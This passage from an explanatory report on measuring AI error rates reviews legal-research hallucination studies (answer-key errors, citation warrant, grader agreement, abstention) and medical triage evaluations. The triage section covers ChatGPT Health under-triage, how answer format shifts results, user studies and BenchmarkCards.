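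A new set of questions can even change which system looks best. Das and colleagues conclude that their main findings held up on the 142 questions their expert wrote. The general advantage of GPT models over Llama, the weakest model in the study, did hold up, but the leading system changed. A firm that chose BM25 with GPT-5 because it had the lowest rate on the original civil code questions (8.3%) would have seen a rate of 33.8% on the expert's questions. One of the Llama systems had the same rate on those questions, while GPT-4 with a different search method had a rate of 8.5%.

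### Adding rare and dangerous cases

A random sample may miss rare questions where a wrong answer could lose a client's case. The firm should add some deliberately, such as questions about appeal deadlines, repealed rules, and cases that a higher court has overturned. It should keep these separate from the random sample or weight them by how often they occur. Suppose a tool gets 20 of 200 ordinary questions wrong and 20 of 50 false-premise questions wrong. The pooled error rate is 40 / 250, or 16%. If only 4% of the questions in actual use have a false premise, the expected error rate is 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 40% = 11.2%. Both the 11.2% and the 40% are useful to the firm, but the 16% depends on how many false-premise questions it added to the test.

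Court records are a good source of dangerous cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a public tracker maintained by Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. The firm can use examples like these to write test questions.

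The tracker can't provide an error rate, because nobody has counted how many court filings people prepared with AI. A total of 2,203 would be 2.2% of 100,000 filings but 0.02% of ten million. Even with that count, the rate would include only the errors that a judge or an opponent noticed. The number of matters could rise because tools are getting worse, more people are using them, or courts are checking more carefully.

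A controlled experiment can measure how often models fabricate citations, which the tracker can't do because it has no total to divide by. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 fabricated 1.2%, and GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.6%. The number of court filings with fabricated citations grew over the same period, even though all the later rates were far below 25%. Increased use of AI is a likely explanation, and newer models also put more citations in each document.

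Incident counts are no better for comparing products. Afane and colleagues note that most reported incidents involved consumer chatbots rather than commercial legal research products. This may be because the commercial products are more reliable, because fewer people use them, or because their users are mostly lawyers who check the results.

### Writing the reference answers

The evaluator needs a reference answer for each question, and even experts get some of these answers wrong. Afane and colleagues used 1,647 yes/no questions based on a survey of state unemployment law that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile. One of the tools they tested was STARA, a statutory research system that some of them had built. STARA had 181 apparent false positives, where it found a state rule that the Department had not listed. The researchers read the statutes and found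 that STARA was right in 135 of these cases.

At least 8% of the reference answers were therefore wrong, and a tool that answered every question correctly would have scored no more than 92%. The researchers found no gaps in Arizona or Kentucky but nine in Michigan, or 29% of the questions about that state. A firm that used this answer key to compare a tool's accuracy across states could have concluded that the tool was bad at Michigan law when the errors were in the key.

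The corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They also made the comparison with Westlaw (58%) and Lexis+ AI (64%) less fair, because the researchers did not recheck all of the commercial products' answers. On three types of question where they did check, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw. A full recheck would probably change the commercial scores too, although most of Westlaw's apparent false positives were real errors. A firm that corrects its answer key should regrade every product with the new key.

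Some apparent errors came from vague questions. Michigan's code still contains a method of calculating benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and Indiana's contains one for claims filed before July 2012. The questions did not say whether an expired rule counted as a yes. Each reference answer should state the date on which it is correct, the jurisdiction, the kinds of source it covers, and the authorities that support it. The evaluator should also save a copy of those sources, because the law may change before the next test.

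### Defining an error

Magesh and colleagues judged each answer on correctness and, if it was correct, on whether its citations supported it. For example, the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. An answer that denies this right exists is incorrect. An answer that affirms it but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded, and one that affirms it without citing anything is ungrounded.

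The researchers counted incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals or ungrounded answers as incomplete. This definition of hallucination is broader than the one some companies use in their marketing. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it gave a real case by a different judge.

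The researchers tested three RAG products and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

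When Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer, it was wrong or misgrounded about half the time. The tool searched only a collection of practice guides, so it often had nothing on the question. If incomplete answers count as harmless, it looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. The rates for general chatbots are older still. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, in which GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%. In Magesh and colleagues' test, GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time. The lower rate does not show that GPT-4 had improved, because the two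 studies used different questions and definitions.

Two products with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. In Afane and colleagues' test, precision is the share of a tool's yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of existing rules that the tool found.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, before correction | 83% | 76% | 87% |

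Westlaw found most of the rules but also reported many that did not exist. Lexis+ AI missed most of them. A lawyer who plans to read every statute on the list could still use Westlaw's results as a starting point, but no amount of reading would reveal the rules that Lexis+ AI left out. The accuracy figures also need a baseline. Westlaw's 596 false positives, together with its precision and recall, imply that only about 40% of the reference answers were yes. A tool that said no every time would then have scored about 60%, roughly as well as the two commercial products. (The paper's own baseline implies that half the answers were yes, which would make it 50%.)

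### Counting answers or claims

Longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong. Westlaw's answers in the 2024 test averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which may explain part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. To separate length from reliability, Das and colleagues divided each answer into individual claims and calculated both the share of claims that were hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

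On the GDPR, the system that combined BM25 with GPT-5 made errors in 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers. Its answers averaged about 18 claims. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 18 would be 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or 24%, so the two rates are consistent. The rate by answer matters more to a lawyer who copies whole answers into a brief. The rate by claim matters more to one who takes a single claim from each answer and is equally likely to take any of them.

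A per-claim error rate can also make a model that says little look better than it is. In the Japanese study, GPT-4o hallucinated 10% to 12% of its legal references, while o3 hallucinated 23% to 35%, depending on the prompt. But o3 cited more than four times as many authorities, and law professors and other legal experts gave its essays an average of about 30 out of 100, compared with 17 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made fewer false references partly because its answers contained less.

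Das and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. They also published a stricter rate that counted only contradictions. For GPT-5 with the E5 search method, the per-answer rate on the GDPR fell from 36.2% to 5.3% under the stricter definition, so most of its hallucinations were unsupported additions. But on the civil code, four of the eight systems had a higher strict rate than ordinary rate. That is impossible if contradicted claims are a subset of hallucinated ones, so there may be an error in the figures or an unexplained difference in how the researchers calculated them. The strict rates are weak evidence until someone resolves this.

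### Testing whether an authority supports the claim

The easiest citation check is whether the source exists, but a real source can be just as misleading. In a position paper, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring what they call legal warrant. A claim has warrant if the cited authority meets five conditions:

- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies to the user's jurisdiction and circumstances.
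- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it, so that a dissenting opinion, for example, does not appear as binding law.

In the main example, a user has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would pass a test of whether the citation exists and is on topic, even though it gives this user the wrong deadline.

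To measure warrant, a grader lists every claim in an answer that could affect what the user does and links each to the authority offered for it. The grader then labels how well the authority supports each claim. The authority may support the claim directly, by inference or only in part. It may also contradict the claim, not address it, or not apply to the case. In the example, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) doesn't apply because the other party is a federal agency. The seventh label, "unsettled", is for questions on which valid authorities conflict or none decides the matter.

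Taranukhin and Shwartz tried this on 18 answers they had written to include such traps. The trial shows that graders can use the labels, but it can't show how often real tools fail this way. The tracker's 933 matters with real but unsupportive authorities suggest the problem is common enough to measure.

The main objection is that the test takes a lot of expert time. The paper estimates that a first benchmark of 250 questions would produce 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and authorities and take 125 to 250 hours. That is about five minutes per pair, which seems optimistic if the grader has to read a court decision and check whether later ones have changed it. The paper acknowledges that hard items could take longer and recommends starting with a narrow topic such as appeal deadlines. The firm could also reduce the time by checking warrant only for claims that its lawyers would put in a brief.

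### Weighting errors by severity

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose three levels of risk, so that a wrong deadline counts for more than a wrong date in a case's history. Low-risk claims are background unlikely to change what the user does, medium-risk claims may affect planning, and high-risk claims concern matters such as deadlines, eligibility and detention. A tool that states an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit for how it handled the question, however good the rest of the answer was.

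Severity depends on the direction of an error as well as its subject. A user who thinks a 60-day appeal deadline is 30 days may rush, or may give up on day 40 when there is still time. A user who thinks a 30-day deadline is 60 days may lose the right to appeal. The firm should assign severity levels before testing. Otherwise, it may be tempted to call an error minor because its preferred product made it.

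### Recording confidence and abstention

For each answer, the evaluator should record any confidence the tool states and whether it answered, asked for more information or declined. The prompt can affect all of these. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with those of the legal products. GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time, and the instruction may have raised that rate by making it less likely to express doubt.

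A test should also include questions for which the right response is to abstain. Demir built such a test from the 5,314 test questions in CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings (the legal conclusions of courts) belongs to that case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the correct holding with a wrong one in 1,670 questions. Demir tested both ordinary language models and decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text.

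| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate on the original test, but pplx-decider was much more likely to choose a wrong holding when the right one was missing. Jev did so least often, but it also abstained on a quarter of the questions it could have answered. All the ordinary language models were inexpensive and used little or no reasoning, so stronger models may do better.

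Demir combines the two kinds of error in a weighted total, k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than needlessly sending a lawyer to check an answer. On the questions with the sixth option, Gemini alone produced 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews per 100 questions. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4 and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7. If k is 1, the totals are almost equal, at 21.4 for Gemini alone and 22.1 for the combination. If k is 5, they are 95.0 and 59.7, so the combination is clearly better.

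No one has measured k for legal research, so the firm would have to choose a value. The result also depends on how often the right authority is missing. Demir removed it from 31% of the questions, but the share in the firm's own research could be much higher or lower. If the firm records the two kinds of error separately, it can recalculate the result using its own share.

### Checking the graders

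A measured error rate also includes the graders' mistakes. In Magesh and colleagues' study, three people graded the answers, and a fourth independently graded a random sample of 48, using only the written instructions. The fourth grader agreed with the original grade on 41 of the 48 (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree, was 0.77.

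That is good agreement for such complex answers, but 48 is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. Disagreements matter most if they favour one product. If graders are as likely to be too strict as too lenient with every product, their mistakes partly cancel in a comparison. If graders miss more errors in long answers, a product that writes long answers will look better than it is. The firm can reduce this risk by hiding product names from the graders and having two lawyers grade a sample of each product's answers. Choi and colleagues had only one person check for hallucinations, so there is no way to estimate how reliable those labels are.

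Automated graders are cheaper, but they must be tested too. Liu and colleagues did this by planting errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, which were unlikely to contain AI-written text. They used five types of error: a citation to a case that doesn't exist, a case name that doesn't match the citation, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a false description of what the court decided. They also added language models' descriptions of court decisions. Because they knew where the errors were, they could measure how many each grader found.

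GPT-5, with search tools, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code software, found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the false descriptions, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. If the firm used GPT-5 to grade a tool that gave 100 wrong page numbers, it would catch only about 53 of them. False alarms would also make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary legal work, where errors are less common than in the test, because the researchers had put errors in half of the brief excerpts.

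Many false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A grader like this would penalise a tool that cites obscure but real cases. Before using an automated grader, the firm should have lawyers check a random sample of both the answers the grader passed and those it flagged, because checking only the flagged answers would not reveal the errors it missed.

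## How test format and users change the result, with medical triage as the example

Two tests of the same domain can produce different error rates even when both have sound questions and careful graders. They may ask for the answer in different ways, or only one may include a human user. There is good evidence for both effects in medical triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is recommending more.

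### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results and vital signs.

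The researchers then made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. This gave 960 responses. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

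Three physicians set the correct levels. In half of the vignettes, two neighbouring levels were acceptable. The table shows the other half, where only one level was correct.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

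Pooled accuracy was 66%, higher than the accuracy at either end of the scale. The errors at the two ends also could do different amounts of harm. ChatGPT Health over-triaged the patient in 83 of the 128 nonurgent responses, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, and never sent any of these patients to the emergency department. In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it told a patient who needed emergency care to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

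### Two conditions behind the emergency figure

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, each about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The published totals are enough to separate the results for the two conditions.

| Condition | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Under-triaged, with findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
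| DKA | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |

The average of 52% does not match the rate for either condition. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection) and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including those would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither rate estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses its users' emergencies, because the researchers did not choose the six conditions to match the emergencies that users have. Sixteen variants of one vignette also provide much less information than sixteen different patients would.

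In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the product recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. The results fit this explanation, but two conditions are too few to establish it.

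When a 27-year-old patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal test results to the same message. This finding doesn't depend on the four-letter scale, and it is hard to explain as anything but a fault in the product, because normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

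OpenAI objected to the study's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that it was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, rather than for giving one answer to a single message.

### The same cases in four formats

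In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Their first study used 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. For an asthma attack, the researchers changed only the answer format. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs, GPT-5.2 in 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 6. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it in all 25 runs. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

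The October 2026 version of the paper no longer claims that forced choices generally make models appear worse than they are, which was roughly the conclusion of an earlier version, because a second study, on the original vignettes, found the opposite. The researchers took one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, in which the patient was a white man who mentioned no obstacle and nobody else's opinion, and gave them to six models in four formats. Two formats kept the original wording, and two used a rewrite in a patient's style with the same facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

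| Message | Form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

An answer counted as accurate if it fell within the range the original physicians had accepted. By that standard, ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 messages, about the same as the six models scored in the exact original format.

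Free text lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the message was written in a patient's style, but hardly at all when it kept the original wording. Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points across the four formats, while under-triage on the emergency vignettes tripled between the first format and the last. Overall accuracy alone would therefore have understated how much format affects safety.

### Turning prose into a letter

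Two language models scored each free-text answer by assigning a letter to its main recommendation. In the DKA vignette without test results, the tested models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders often scored this as C. When the six tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 responses.

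Part of the problem is that the scale has no level for advice to see someone today, which is more urgent than C (up to 48 hours) but less urgent than D (now). On the emergency vignettes, a grader who chooses C counts that advice as under-triage, while one who chooses D counts it as correct. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage on these vignettes got a C, the level just below D.

The models' advice was also often conditional. In 60% of all free-text answers to patient-style messages, the recommendation to seek more urgent care depended on information the model did not yet have, and 37% of the answers included a direct question to the patient. A single-letter answer can't express conditional advice. But such advice is only safe if the patient follows it, and neither study tested whether patients would.

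A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe. The physician's choice of care level fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of 15 disputed cases, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements between doctors. This is one physician's opinion on a sample chosen to include hard cases, so it raises doubts about the answer key but doesn't show how often the key is wrong.

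Changing the instructions can shift results even more than changing the format. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and choose one of four care levels, GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74.2% in free text to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. Each score came from a single run. An early version of the scoring program had misread answers containing formatting marks and reported over-triage that never happened, much like the parser that produced false confidence figures in Cacioli's atlas.

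### How far each study goes

Ramaswamy and colleagues show that ChatGPT Health repeatedly under-triaged one asthma case in the format they used in January 2026, but they don't show how often it fails in ordinary conversations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that measured triage accuracy depends on the format, which doesn't establish that ChatGPT Health would have given better advice in another one. Because each format produced a new set of answers, they also can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy came from changes in the models' advice and how much came only from changes in how it was scored.

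One result suggests that the format was not the only problem. In the original format, the six models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with test results in all 12 responses, but ChatGPT Health chose C when given the same message in the same format. For the asthma patient without test results, the six models also chose C in 8 of 12 responses. Either current models share a weakness on that case or the physicians' answer was too strict.

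The replication's 17% is also not directly comparable with the original 52%, because the replication tested only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On that variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency in four. For the asthma patient, it answered D on that variant, which included no test results, but C on the other 15.

A hospital that tests a model on only one variant of a case can miss failures. In a smaller experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the DKA case that omitted test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants that didn't include another person's opinion, but in only one of the eight that did.

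### Giving the model a chance to ask

OpenAI's objection assumes that a model in a real conversation will ask for missing facts before it gives advice. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested this assumption in *CARE-Bench*. They rewrote 500 cases from sources such as medical dialogues and consultations as one to three successive messages from a patient. After each message, the model must choose one of four actions: ask for more information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend nonurgent care, or recommend urgent care. The right action can change as the patient reveals more.

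For example, a user might write only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The right response is to ask a few questions and briefly mention precautions. ChatGPT-5.5 instead gave self-care advice, then a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person might never reach them.

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 messages and scored them by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one action, and macro-F1 averages F1 equally over the four actions. The models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 out of 100 without instructions, and between 46.9 and 63.4 when told to be brief, safe and focused on action. Even with that instruction, the models kept to asking for information in only 33.5% of responses where that was the right action. A conversation lets a model ask questions, but these models often recommended care first.

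The benchmark has the same scoring problem as the free-text replication, because GPT-5.5 had to reduce each response to one of four labels. The patient's messages were also written in advance, so they didn't depend on what the tested model asked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with prepared patient answers to likely questions, which they consider the most important experiment still missing.

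Physicians can also grade free-text answers directly, without automated graders. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (July 2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three models 150 respiratory questions. Two physicians, who didn't know which model wrote each answer, graded the answers against a range of acceptable advice fixed in advance.

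| Model | Under-triage, all 150 questions | Under-triage, 50 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents four errors, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports under-triage rates of 10.0% for ChatGPT, 15.6% for Gemini and 22.2% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. ChatGPT, the best of the three, gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 cases that called for one. The 8% and the three under-triage rates are all well below ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the tests differ too much in their questions, formats and definitions of an acceptable answer to show that triage has improved.

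### What happens when people use the model

A model's advice helps only if the user describes the problem well enough and acts on the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

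The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the patient.

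| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half for that group.

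The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario. In the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message was incomplete in 16, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

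Users also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

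### Objections to the user study

The study's best-known result, the drop from 95% to 34%, is for naming conditions. Choosing the right level of care matters more for triage, and accuracy on that fell by only about 12 points or slightly more, from 56%. A person can go to the emergency department for the right reason without knowing the name of the disease. The scoring of conditions also favours long lists, because one match is enough and wrong guesses are not penalised, so a model that lists six possibilities has more chances than a participant who lists one.

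The participants were not ill. They received £2.25 each and worked from a written description, so they did not feel a real patient's fear or know the symptoms as a patient would. This could have made them less careful than real patients, or calmer and more accurate. The ten scenarios described common conditions, and a chatbot might help people more with a rare condition that is hard to find with a search engine.

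The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but argue that this may not help users. More knowledge would not have helped much when the user left out a key symptom, but a model that asked better questions might have. The CARE-Bench results suggest that models in 2026 still often fail to ask such questions.

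Some users benefit greatly from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a model identified the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. Medical students probably know better than people without medical training which details to report and which suggestions to take seriously. The cases and models also differed from those in Bean and colleagues' study, so comparing the two can't show how much of the benefit came from training. Even so, a hospital should not assume that results from its doctors will hold for its patients.

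### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Simulated patients cost little and face no risk, so developers would like to use them instead of people. In Bean and colleagues' study, they did better than real participants and behaved too uniformly, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. When simulated patients did 10 points better on a scenario, real participants did only 2 to 3 points better on average, with a wide margin of error. The simulations did not predict at all how well real participants would name conditions.

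*SIM-UT* (2026) nevertheless recommends simulated users as standard practice for triage chatbots. Its researchers ran more than 5,000 conversation turns in several languages, with simulated users modelled on the people the chatbots serve in low- and middle-income countries. These simulated users may be more realistic than GPT-4o given a short instruction to act as a patient, but only a comparison with real users could confirm that.

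The two positions are compatible if developers use simulations only to find faults. A simulated user who writes in two languages or withholds a symptom can expose a fault that developers should fix, even if nobody knows how many real users behave that way. A hospital needs to test a triage chatbot with real users to estimate how often it will mislead them.

### Listing what a benchmark assumes

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) proposes that every health benchmark come with a BenchmarkCard, a list of its task and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the messages and whether the model can ask questions. Researchers can check these by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether the patient follows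 the advice. Checking these requires a study of people's behaviour or health.

The benchmark's designers fill in the card once, and anyone who considers using a model compares it with the planned use. For the ChatGPT Health study, the comparison might look like this:

| Question | Type | In the test | In consumer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the messages? | Task | Clinicians | Patients |
| Do they contain all the necessary facts? | Task | Mostly | Often not |
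| Can the model ask questions? | Task | No | Yes |
| Who makes the final decision? | Outcome | The model | The patient |
| What counts as success? | Outcome | Matching the physicians' level | Getting the right care in time |

Raman and colleagues used Bean and colleagues' data to estimate how much each assumption contributed to the drop from 95% to 34%. The models' accuracy fell to 83% when single messages from patients replaced the doctors' descriptions, and to 64% in full conversations. They attribute the remaining 30 points to users, who make the final decision. A better benchmark could therefore remove only about half of the gap, the part that comes from task assumptions. The rest comes from outcome assumptions.

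These shares are rough. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that changing the assumptions in a different order could change them. The 64% is also lower than the 69% average implied by Bean and colleagues' count of conversations in which the model named a relevant condition. Using 69% would make the split 26 and 35 points. The calculation covers only naming conditions, so it doesn't show why people chose the wrong level of care.

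In the proposed five-step procedure, a hospital compares the card with its planned use, collects a sample of real conversations, and measures how much performance drops when the test resembles those conversations. It then ranks the outcome assumptions by importance and tests the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

One objection is cost. Raman and colleagues reply that checking the task assumptions takes only a few samples. That seems optimistic, because reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 83% would take about 100 conversations of each kind. Another objection is that practitioners already know that patients write differently from doctors. Their reply to this is more convincing, because few people would have guessed that moving from one message to a conversation would reduce accuracy more than moving from doctors' wording to patients'.

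Raman and colleagues also write that a hospital can safely deploy a model once the remaining gap between the test and actual use is small. This doesn't follow, because a small gap means that the test predicts performance well, and that performance could still be poor. A test that correctly predicted 48% accuracy on emergencies would be a good reason not to use the model. No one has yet tested whether the cards lead to better decisions.

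### From better advice to better health

The last row of the card is the hardest to check, because most studies measure outcomes that come before a patient's recovery. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial, with 2,069 patients, of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used it alone, and patients found communication easier. These were the trial's main outcomes, but a shorter consultation could be better or worse for a patient's health. Cheng (2026), writing on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that measured both what patients intended to do after using an AI symptom checker and what they did. The study found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care.

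AI Consult, a tool for clinicians in Kenya, reads the notes that a clinician enters during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and found that clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The measured reduction was larger when language models judged the errors than when physicians did.

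*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network of clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

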